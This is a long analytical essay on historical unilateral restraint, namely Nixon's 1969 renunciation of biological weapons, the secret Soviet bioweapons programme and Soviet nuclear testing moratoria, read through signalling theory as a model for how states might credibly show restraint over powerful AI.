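# Historical episodes of unilateral technological restraint as models for signals on AI

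## How can giving something up tell a rival what you intend?

Unilateral restraint means stopping, limiting or giving up a capability without first getting rivals to do the same. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1985 while American testing went on, and in 1991 the two countries each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. South Africa dismantled a small, secret nuclear arsenal at about the same time. Under an arms control treaty, each party gives something up on condition that the other does too, usually with agreed ways of checking. A government that acts alone sets no such condition, so its rival may accept the concession and give nothing in return.

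Arms control specialists often call such steps unilateral initiatives. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the term for measures by which a state or group of states reduces or eliminates weapons "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". The idea is narrower than unilateral disarmament. The essay *Unilateral Initiatives* describes a series of steps that weaken the sender's own forces, none large enough to rule out reciprocity. Interest in these steps has spread to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use tools from the literature on signals between states to ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI systems to threaten their survival.

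Forms of restraint differ in how much the sender loses and how quickly it could change course. A moratorium is a declared halt that the sender can lift at any time. The test site, engineers and designs stay in place, so the sender loses only what it would have learned or built in the meantime. A cut removes some troops or weapons. Rebuilding takes money and time, but the remaining force may be enough for an attack. Destroying a stock goes further, because the sender must make the weapons again before it can use them, though the people who built them still know how. A sender can also finish a product and then decline to sell, deploy or publish it, as an AI developer does when it trains a model and keeps it inside the company. The sender can still use the product, and outsiders may have only its word that the product exists or works as claimed.

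### What the rival cannot see

A rival watching any of these steps wants to know what the sender will do later, but it can observe equipment, budgets and announcements, not intentions. A state that means no harm may halt its tests because it wants the race to end, but a state that plans to attack in five years may also halt them so that its rival relaxes, spends less and arms later. Governments know this. Bidgood and Revill note that governments have dismissed several past proposals as propaganda aimed at world opinion.

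In the security dilemma, a concept from international relations, two states arm against each other even though both want only to be safe, and each takes the other's weapons as evidence of bad intent. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) attribute the whole problem to uncertainty, because neither state would need to compete if each knew that the other was peaceful. Reassurance, in this literature, means convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it.

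In models of reassurance, one actor sends a signal, an action or statement from which others infer what the sender intends. The sender's hidden intentions are called its type. Most models allow only two types, peaceful and hostile. Real governments are more mixed, but the simplification isolates the difficulty that a hostile sender will copy a peaceful one whenever it benefits from doing so.

Cheap talk is any message that the sender gives up nothing to send, so a hostile sender could send it as easily as a peaceful one. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information when the parties' interests overlap, and that they carry more the closer those interests are. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) points to a later result by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart that one side can sometimes reveal information by talking only after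 the other side has revealed some of its own, so a single declaration may fail where an exchange would succeed.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, for instance by arming, finding new allies or striking first. In that setting, an adversary's words alone can change what the threatened state believes. A menacing statement can be believable because it risks provoking one of those reactions. Friendly statements carry no such risk, and a hostile state would also want its rival to believe them, so reassurance has to rest mostly on actions.

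The usual answer is a costly signal, an action that a peaceful actor would take but a hostile one would lose too much by faking. Yoder and Haynes give two examples, a cut in military investment and a refusal to take an easy opportunity to expand. Both limit what a state can conquer, which is a serious loss to a state bent on conquest but a much smaller one to a peaceful state.

The word "costly" can mislead here, because a rival may learn nothing from even a very expensive step if it would hurt a hostile government no more than a peaceful one. A rival also learns nothing from a step that suits both kinds of government. For example, a hostile government short of money will scrap a useless weapon as readily as a peaceful one will.

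### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can quantify this. Suppose a rival is initially 40% confident that the sender is peaceful. If peaceful and hostile senders are equally likely to make a certain gesture, seeing it leaves the rival's confidence at 40%.

Suppose that 40 of 100 possible senders are peaceful and 60 are hostile, and that peaceful senders make the gesture 90% of the time and hostile ones 80% of the time. Then 36 peaceful senders and 48 hostile ones make the gesture, so seeing it raises the rival's confidence that the sender is peaceful from 40% to 36/84, or 43%. If hostile senders make the gesture only 30% of the time, 18 of them make it, and the rival's confidence rises to 36/54, or 67%.

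The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the rates at which peaceful and hostile senders make the gesture, which is 9 to 8 in the weak case and 3 to 1 in the strong one. The gesture's overall frequency does not matter. If only 30% of peaceful senders and 10% of hostile ones made it, the rival would still put the chance that the sender is peaceful at 67%. The absence of the gesture is also evidence, so in the 90-and-30 case a rival that waits for it and does not see it should lower its estimate from 40% to about 9%.

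This assumes that the two rates are known. In practice the rival has to guess how often a hostile sender would do the same thing, and two observers who guess differently will draw different conclusions from the same event, even if both reason well.

### Kydd's condition

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, gives an influential explanation of why a hostile actor would make a gesture less often than a peaceful one. Kydd, who developed the explanation in a 2005 book, argues that reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The gesture must then be risky enough that a hostile actor would not make it, but not so risky that a peaceful one would refuse.

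Yoder and Haynes derive this result from a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (hold back) or defect (compete), and neither knows the other's type. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Peaceful player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

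Both types lose equally from being exploited, but only the hostile type prefers exploiting the other player to cooperating with it. In a single round, a hostile player therefore always defects, while a peaceful player cooperates if it is confident enough that the other player is peaceful too. With these payoffs, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example, a peaceful rival whose confidence rises from 40% to 43% will still compete, but one whose confidence rises to 67% will cooperate.

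Kydd lets the players build trust by adding an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by a weight, α, which represents how much is at stake. Suppose each side starts out 40% confident that the other is peaceful. A hostile player that holds back in the early round gives up α, whichever type it faces. In return, it gets a 40% chance of duping a peaceful opponent in the main round, which is worth 2, so its expected gain is 0.8. It will therefore fake peaceful intent whenever α is below 0.8. A peaceful player that holds back gains α if the opponent is peaceful and loses α if the opponent is hostile, an expected loss of 0.2α. It gets the same 40% chance of a payoff of 2, but from honest cooperation, so it will take the risk as long as α is no more than 4. When α is between 0.8 and 4, only peaceful players hold back, so the gesture is completely credible.

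This is a reply to offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must assume the worst. According to Yoder and Haynes, they object that restraint exposes peaceful states to danger too. On this view, when distrust is high, a meaningful concession is too dangerous for any state to make, and when the danger is low, hostile states will make it as well. Kydd answers that there is always a middle range of stakes in which peaceful states will make the concession and hostile ones won't, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The algebra supports him, because the peaceful player always has slightly less to lose by holding back.

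If the starting confidence is only 10%, the same arithmetic makes a gesture credible only at stakes between 0.2 and 0.25. At 0.15, hostile players would make the gesture too, and at 0.3 even peaceful players would not dare. Governments cannot adjust stakes that finely, and they do not know exactly how much their rivals distrust them. Kydd shows that a credible gesture exists, but not that a frightened government would find it. In laboratory play, distrust also did more damage than the model predicts. The game has both players move at once, whereas a state that acts unilaterally goes first and alone, so the figures illustrate the reasoning but do not measure any real case.

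### Osgood's small steps

Decades before Kydd's model, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to address the same problem. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* described "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT, in which one side announces a series of small concessions and carries them out as promised, inviting the other to respond in kind. Osgood saw an arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equal threats from the other, and he wanted to reverse it. According to *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, each concession had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

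Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American north-west, quotes six of Osgood's rules. The sender announces each step in public before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and explicitly invites some response. It varies the steps by field and region, using cultural, scientific and economic measures as well as military ones, and keeps the opponent from predicting which will come next. It continues for a considerable time even if the opponent does not respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere, but the risk it accepts depends on how far the opponent reciprocates. These rules imply that a sender who gets no reply should carry on with small steps and hold back the larger ones. Osgood compared the process to courtship, in which each side watches the other's moves and sometimes leads, sometimes follows.

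Osgood's remaining rule is that the sender must be sincere, and he expected allies and enemies alike to notice soon if it was not. In Kydd's model nobody notices insincerity, and a hostile player keeps faking for as long as the later prize is worth more than what it gives up now. Persistence is enough to build trust if Osgood was right, but Kydd's model also requires the steps to grow until a hostile player would give up more by faking them than it could gain later.

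A series of gestures can build confidence when one gesture is not enough. If a rival is 10% confident that a sender is peaceful, and sees a gesture that peaceful senders are three times as likely to make as hostile ones, its confidence rises to 25%, which is still too low to act on. A second gesture of equal strength raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, formalized the same idea in a model with many players, in which small initial acts of cooperation overcome mistrust. But the calculation above holds only if each new gesture is as hard to fake as the one before, given everything the sender has already done. A hostile government that has made two minor concessions to lull its rival will probably make a third.

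A single large gesture can sharply raise a rival's confidence, because a state that scraps a whole class of weapons gives up something it would badly miss if its intentions were hostile. But the gesture also leaves the state more exposed. If the rival does not respond, the state has already given up what it had to offer, and it cannot raise or lower the risk depending on the rival's reply, as GRIT requires.

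The two approaches also differ over reversibility. Osgood's steps are reversible so that the sender stays safe. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that hope for reciprocation to choose measures that are "difficult to reverse" and involve enough sacrifice to show genuine interest. Both pieces of advice make sense, but they conflict, because a hostile state could easily take a reversible step too. A government following GRIT accepts that each step will be less persuasive in exchange for less danger, and relies on the sequence of steps to make up the difference.

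### Costs that come later, and senders who change

Osgood's rule of announcing a step beforehand also turns the step into a promise, which the sender can break. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes costs that leaders bear at once, such as the expense of mobilising troops, from costs that they bear only if they break their word, mainly imposed by audiences at home. Destroying a stockpile imposes a cost immediately, while a pledge never to rebuild it imposes one only if the government breaks it.

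In standard signalling models, the sender's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest object that the people who run a government change, and that those who stay can change their aims, particularly if they gain far more power. A rival might fully trust a president and still worry about the president's successor. To such a rival, a destroyed factory is more reassuring than even a sincere moratorium, because the successor would have to rebuild the factory.

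### What to ask of each case

Any historical episode of restraint raises the questions of whether the step was sincere and how much a hostile government would have lost by taking it in the sender's position. Governments give things up to save money, to quiet protest at home or to embarrass an opponent, as well as to calm a rivalry, and they can have several of these motives at once. The loss to a hostile government may be close to nothing if the weapon was obsolete or the sender had just finished a round of testing.

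How much a halt tells a rival depends partly on whether the sender can undo it, and how fast. A rival that needs a year to respond has little use for a halt that the sender can end in a week.

Rivals may not be able to see that a state has given something up. Bidgood and Revill observe that unilateral steps usually come without agreed inspections. Rivals then rely on their own satellites, seismometers and other instruments, which arms controllers call national technical means. These detect an underground explosion far more easily than work in a closed laboratory. The side showing restraint can help by opening its sites or records even though no treaty requires it, a practice known as demonstrative verification.

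"The rival" is shorthand for intelligence analysts, ministers, generals, legislators and allied governments, who start with different degrees of trust and make different guesses about what a hostile state would do. The same act of restraint can persuade one of them enough to respond and leave another's view unchanged.

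## Did the Soviet Union believe that the United States had given up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Over the next three years Americans destroyed their stocks while reporters watched. Meanwhile, the Soviet government secretly founded a biological weapons programme that became by far the largest in the world. Most of what historians know about that decision comes from Soviet scientists who spoke about it later. Their accounts suggest that many of the officers and scientists involved either did not believe Nixon or heard from their superiors that he had lied. Soviet diplomats nevertheless changed their position, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty banning the weapons.

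### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Nixon told the public that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might set off global epidemics. He renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, confined future research to defence, such as immunisation, and ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return, saying only that he hoped other nations would follow. He also endorsed a draft treaty against biological weapons that Britain had presented at the United Nations disarmament conference that August.

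Nixon was more cautious about chemical weapons. He reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use lethal chemicals, extended the promise to incapacitating ones, and moved to bring the country into the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. But the United States kept its chemical arsenal so it could retaliate.

The announcement left out toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium but cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so officials could have classed it as either a chemical or a biological weapon. Without a ruling, the army could have destroyed the bacterium and kept the poison. *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper on the question, circulated privately in January 1970 and is among the key documents in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological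 Weapons Decision 1969*, a Harvard collection. Members of Congress also pointed out the gap, and in February Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins.

### Why the step cost Washington little

In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was "increasingly concerned" about the chemical and biological programmes and how they looked to the public. Kissinger responded on 28 May by ordering the government-wide review that led to the announcement.

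Laird had reason to worry about how American policy looked. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which the Soviet Union denounced as "a crime against humanity". A scientists' petition with 5,000 signatures demanded an end to the herbicides and a full review of policy. Open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea had also caused controversy. At the United Nations, a group of non-aligned states wanted to interpret the Geneva Protocol as covering tear gas and herbicides, and American diplomats expected "considerable difficulties" there if Washington had not settled its position.

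According to Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 study of the decision for the National Defense University, the President's Science Advisory Committee gave the review a mostly discouraging assessment of biological weapons. The committee accepted that they could be potent and cost less to produce than chemical weapons, but found that they acted slowly, worked unreliably in the field, had unpredictable effects and kept badly in storage. It saw little use for them in battle and only limited value in deterrence, and it recommended that the government stop making and stockpiling them while continuing defensive work. After much disagreement between agencies, the National Security Council met on 18 November and reached a similar view, judging the "military retaliatory value" of the weapons to be "not great". It chose to keep a strong chemical capability, partly as a deterrent. Nixon announced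 the decision a week later.

The American weapons had some military value. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the reviewer argues that the programme "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when Nixon ended it. According to Bidgood and Revill, extensive trials on land and at sea had convinced the army that, by its own calculations, it could mount a large-scale attack. But the country had only a limited stock of agents and few means of delivering them. Officers generally disliked the weapons, and strategists struggled to say what they would add to an already large nuclear arsenal.

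A hostile American government would have had much the same to gain and lose by renouncing biological weapons. It would still have had its nuclear and chemical weapons, and it might even have gained from a general ban on biological ones. In 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had warned that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical capability. A nuclear superpower has an interest in keeping cheap weapons of mass killing away from poorer states, whether or not it means its rivals harm. Either a hostile or a well-meaning government could therefore have taken the step, so it was weak evidence of American intentions. The United States also gave up little, which is a reason not to generalise too freely from the case.

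Nixon's attitude fits this reading. He left the renunciation out of his memoirs and privately spoke dismissively of the treaty that followed, though he did want people to see him as a peacemaker. Bidgood and Revill, citing Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), add that he treated biological weapons as a military or political matter, not an ethical one. The United States did give up the weapons, so none of this makes the renunciation insincere, but its sincerity was hard to infer from the act alone, particularly in Moscow, where officials had no access to National Security Council minutes.

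### What Soviet observers could see

Bidgood and Revill found no sign that the administration had privately prepared Moscow for the announcement, although Kissinger did speak to the British embassy the day before. The reassurance had to come from what the Americans did afterwards, much of it in public. In July 1971 they began destroying the agents and converting the plants to other uses. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that American and foreign reporters witnessed the disposal. In their longer 2012 history, Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg conclude that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers unquestionably followed the coverage. The US government also published more about its chemical and biological research. The episode is an early example of demonstrative verification, which AI developers might also adopt.

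In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, accepted an invitation to tour former weapons laboratories that the US government was turning over to the National Cancer Institute. Three other officials went with him. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it, because the conversion had hardly begun. At a press conference after the tour, Petrovsky complained of the "superficiality" of the visit. Wade thought the Russians showed no sign of being impressed by the significance of the change.

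The tour also came late, nearly three years after the announcement and four months after the two governments signed the treaty. By Zilinskas's dating, the Soviet leadership had already approved its new programme.

Soviet officials came to argue that the Americans had closed or converted their military laboratories but had passed the forbidden work to universities and to chemical and biotechnology companies. Even an early and thorough inspection of the laboratories would not have settled the matter, because an empty army laboratory was consistent with both this theory and the American account. To test the theory, inspectors would have needed access to campuses and private firms across the United States, which no one offered and the American government could not easily have granted.

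Sergei Rogov, director of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies in Moscow, later told Western interviewers that, because of the Cold War mentality, the Soviet military would have rejected American assurances about biological weapons whatever the United States did to prove them. He may be right, but he was a civilian recalling how soldiers thought, and his explanation conveniently blames no one for Soviet disbelief.

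Other Russian testimony needs even more caution. Some Russian scholars still contend that American weapons research continued after 1969. CISSM's *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) recounts that in 1998 senior officers who had run the Soviet programme began to revive accusations against the United States that had been dormant for a decade or more. One of them, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneev, had headed the directorate responsible for Soviet biological weapons until 1992. Officers like him had an obvious interest in claiming that they had only responded to an American threat.

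### The secret decision in Moscow

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s and had weaponized anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, claimed that the high command had considered ending it. Most senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics. It recovered slowly after Lysenko lost official support in 1964.

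The ministry was therefore already divided when Nixon made his announcement. Zilinskas suggests that the announcement may have strengthened the Soviet officers who wanted to close their own programme, since the Americans had evidently concluded that the weapons lacked military value. This would not have required anyone in Moscow to trust Nixon, because a general who considered him an enemy could still have agreed that biological weapons were a waste of money.

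Yuri Ovchinnikov was one of the two men who did most to defeat the sceptics. A biochemist and Party member, he became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. He knew how far Soviet biology lagged behind the West. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from the weapons programme in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biotechnology for weapons. He reportedly modelled the letter on one that a physicist had sent Stalin in 1938 about the atomic bomb. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's letter and knew of its contents from friends in the Academy.

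Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed almost unanimously that he had been the programme's most influential advocate. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the power and money that came with them. If they were right, the programme owed a great deal to a struggle over research budgets that the United States could not have settled.

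The other advocate, Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, had directed the military's biological work since the 1950s and stood to lose it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov told his colleagues that the Americans had moved their programme into companies and universities. He has no record of such a conversation and infers it from Smirnov's position and later statements by Soviet officials. The American press supplied material for the argument. In 1970 the journal of the US Army's staff college ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only certain populations. Such an article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American journal.

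Smirnov's view of the weapons would also have affected how he read the renunciation. Because he thought them powerful, giving them up for nothing would have seemed so foolish to him that he would have thought a trick more likely. An officer who thought them nearly worthless would have found the renunciation easy to believe, but it would have been little evidence of American intentions, so he would not have come to trust the United States either.

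The programme also had military motives. The General Staff, which planned Soviet strategy, believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces. Planners could imagine spreading smallpox or plague among the survivors of a nuclear exchange, and Ovchinnikov could offer strains that resisted vaccines or antibiotics. The Soviet Union also feared China, whose troops it had fought on their shared border in 1969. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists where the Soviet Union would have used the weapons, a significant proportion answered China. Even complete trust in Nixon would not have eased that fear.

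The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence but may have welcomed the proposal for political reasons. He was pursuing better relations with Washington against opposition at home, and a secret weapons project could show his critics that he had not become too conciliatory. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to obtain credit and technology, while continuing large military programmes.

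In 1971 a top-secret edict gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that would do much of the work. The General Staff set up a new 15th Directorate, headed by Smirnov, to run the programme. Zilinskas usually dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the programme to about 1972. A later director of Ovchinnikov's old institute dated the first of the joint Party and government decrees to 1973. This uncertainty about the dates makes it harder to judge how much a deception by American intelligence contributed.

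### The double agent

American intelligence passed false reports to Moscow that the United States was running a clandestine biological weapons programme despite Nixon's renunciation. It did so through several channels, including Dmitri Polyakov, a general in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, who was secretly working for the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the CIA. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and specialist on the Soviet Union, brought the affair to wider notice, and his *Polyakov's Run* (2000) raised the question whether the Americans had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, called the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

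The dates make the campaign's importance less clear. The Federation's summary puts it in the late 1960s, though Nixon did not end the real American programme until the last weeks of 1969. Soviet leaders intensified their work in January 1973, at about the time that false reports were arriving. Those reports cannot have caused the edict of 1971, although they may have helped to justify the expansion. Earlier reports could have influenced the original decision, but they would have reached leaders who were already worried. In the index of the closed Central Committee files, Garthoff found a reference to a decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological programme, which was real at the time, and called for Soviet preparations in response.

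The deception probably did more to sustain Soviet suspicion than to create it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas similarly judge that it may have reinforced an existing belief and given the Soviet programme some impetus. Without the false reports, Ovchinnikov would still have wanted money, Smirnov would still have wanted to save his directorate, and the Soviet Union would still have faced China across its border. But the reports must have weakened whatever effect the public destruction had. An intelligence service is likely to trust a secret report over a press tour, because it assumes that the other side never meant it to see the report. Any Soviet sceptic who cited the empty plants as a reason to save money would have had to explain away the GRU's own intelligence.

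It is also unclear who in Moscow was deceived. Zilinskas argues that the heads of the KGB, the state security service, and of the GRU must have seen enough raw intelligence to know that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told their subordinates. The GRU often exaggerated American strength to help the generals win funds. Zilinskas's argument is weaker for the GRU than for the KGB, since a GRU general was delivering the false reports.

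All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory KGB briefings, at which officers told them that the Americans had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union needed one too. Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals made a similar charge in the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing Pentagon budget papers as evidence that the Americans had developed plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Such statements show what Soviet officials wanted others to believe, but are much weaker evidence of what the officials themselves believed.

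Documents from the time could settle some of this, but Russia still keeps the files on the original decision closed. The scientists who talked had worked mainly in Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made decisions. A few high-level papers from late in the programme are now public. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has posted Soviet documents in which senior figures under Mikhail Gorbachev, including the foreign and defence ministers, discuss how to conceal the work. One is a memo to Gorbachev from May 1990. These papers show that the leadership knew of the deception by then, but not what Brezhnev's generals thought of Nixon's renunciation two decades earlier.

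### A treaty without inspectors

The renunciation had more effect on the disarmament talks in Geneva. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical ones for later, but the Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for both. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position might be softening, and by the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had presented its own draft of a treaty on biological weapons alone. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff called it a "substantial shift toward our position".

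The Americans and the Soviets then took over the negotiations and greatly weakened the British draft. On 5 August 1971 they released identical texts, and in April 1972 they signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. In 1970 Alva Myrdal, the Swedish ambassador, had described Nixon's step as the only act since the Second World War to achieve true disarmament by removing weapons from arsenals.

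How much credit Nixon deserves for the treaty is debatable. Bidgood and Revill conclude that his decision gave the talks momentum, but they also cite the Soviet quarrel with China and the economic strain of the arms race, both of which made better relations with Washington attractive. The two governments seem to have treated the convention as a step toward talks on nuclear weapons, which mattered far more to them. Still, the renunciation removed one obstacle. Once the United States had decided to destroy its own germ weapons, it could accept a separate ban on them without giving up any more military capability, and the ban left its chemical weapons untouched.

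The Soviet Union also had little to lose by joining the ban, though for a different reason. The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins except for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may need a dangerous strain of anthrax to make a vaccine, so whether the work is legal depends on the laboratory's purpose, which outsiders cannot see. The convention created no inspectorate. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow could therefore sign whether or not it intended to comply, so its signature gave Washington very weak evidence of its intentions.

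Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the convention's most important provisions when it signed. The state kept its biological weapons programme more secret than its nuclear weapons because the work was about to become illegal. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over parts of the city and six villages beyond it. The authorities closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. The programme ran for about twenty years until Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, ordered it to stop and publicly admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials again insisted that the work had only been defensive.

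## Why did Washington treat Soviet halts in nuclear testing as propaganda?

Outsiders can check a halt in nuclear testing much more easily than an end to germ weapons work, but that did not make the Soviet promise to stop testing more persuasive. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests for nearly 19 months, starting in August 1985. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time, and many officials in Ronald Reagan's administration dismissed the halt as a stunt. Some of their reasons were much better than others, and the oldest went back to Nikita Khrushchev.

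### The pause that ended in 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a test series, and the United States was a few weeks from starting a large one in the Pacific. Washington could go ahead and look like the obstacle to peace, or cancel and lose the results. It went ahead, and the Soviets resumed testing that autumn. From early November, however, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing for almost three years while their diplomats negotiated a test ban in Geneva.

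The Soviet government ended its halt in testing with almost no warning, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would test again and setting off the first bomb on 1 September. Dozens more followed in about two months, including the largest ever exploded, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while the diplomats were still talking. The United States did not begin a large atmospheric series until the following April.

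Americans' memory of this episode was incomplete. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and France, an American ally, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961 American officials were also considering resuming tests. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of official papers from that month, includes a memorandum of 18 August on a "possible announcement on resumption of testing". But the Soviets resumed first, and they had not announced their preparations.

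Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs and later his ambassador in Moscow, wrote in his memoirs that many of his colleagues distrusted any halt without provisions for verification. They remembered Khrushchev's halt and, as Bidgood and Revill quote Matlock, were determined "never to be taken in again".

### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

In January 1985 the Center for Defense Information, an American pressure group, proposed a worldwide halt to nuclear testing. In April, a month after Gorbachev became Soviet leader, the Soviets replied that they were ready to stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. On 10 June Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan to suggest that both countries stop "as soon as possible". In his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President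 Reagan*, George Shultz saw nothing particularly new in the letter.

Gorbachev then announced a unilateral halt to testing, telling Reagan by letter on 28 July and the world on 29 July. The Soviet diplomat V. Safronchuk (1985) circulated the announcement at the United Nations in his *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. In it Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union wished "to set a good example" and would continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States also refrained from testing. He renewed the promise several times, usually with a new deadline or condition.

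| Date | What the Soviet government announced |
|---|---|
| 29 July 1985 | A halt from 6 August until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stops too |
| January 1986 | An extension to 31 March, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| March 1986 | An extension until the next American test |
| April 1986 | Freedom to resume, after American tests on 22 March and 10 April |
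| May 1986 | A renewal until 6 August, in a speech on the Chernobyl accident |
| August 1986 | An extension to 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | A resumption, but only after the first American test of 1987 |
| February 1987 | The end of the halt, after an American test |

In April 1986 the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. It still conducted no nuclear tests for another ten months.

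### Had the Soviets finished testing?

In August 1985 Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". If so, a joint halt would have kept the United States from catching up. In a reply to Gorbachev drafted that month (Reagan Library, *1985 Correspondence*), his aides made the narrower claim that there had been an "apparent acceleration and completion" of the tests that the Soviet Union needed for 1985. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the same charge in *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, which attacked a congressional resolution calling for talks on a complete test ban.

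The yearly totals show no acceleration. According to figures Russia published in 1996, which include explosions for civil purposes such as mining, the Soviet Union carried out 25 tests in 1983, 27 in 1984 and 10 in the seven months before the halt, a rate of about 17 a year. Soviet officials also argued at the time that the two countries had tested about equally often in 1985. Yearly totals cannot rule out a burst of tests in the last few weeks, though, and some American officials believed they had seen one.

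The narrow claim may well have been right, in which case Moscow gave up little in the first five months. But Reagan's broader claim was wrong. In December 1985 Gorbachev told him, in a letter that the National Security Archive has posted in Russian, that the decision had not been easy, because the Soviet side had its own programmes and "concrete practical needs". Gorbachev had every reason to say so, whether or not it was true. The Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a secret note to the Party's Central Committee a year later, is better evidence because Soviet officials wrote it for one another. In it, the defence minister and four other senior figures counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that holding off any longer "might cause harm to our security". They proposed to test in 1987 at about the same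 rate as before the halt. By September 1987 the Soviets had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

Some of the men who signed the note spoke for the armed forces and the arms industry, so they may have exaggerated the danger, but the programme they described still had testing to do. The halt therefore became a stronger signal as it went on, because a hostile government would have had more reason to end it after a year in which its rival kept testing. A careful observer would have revised an estimate made in August 1985, but the White House did not visibly do so. In December 1986 a spokesman said that whether the Soviets resumed testing was "their business" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

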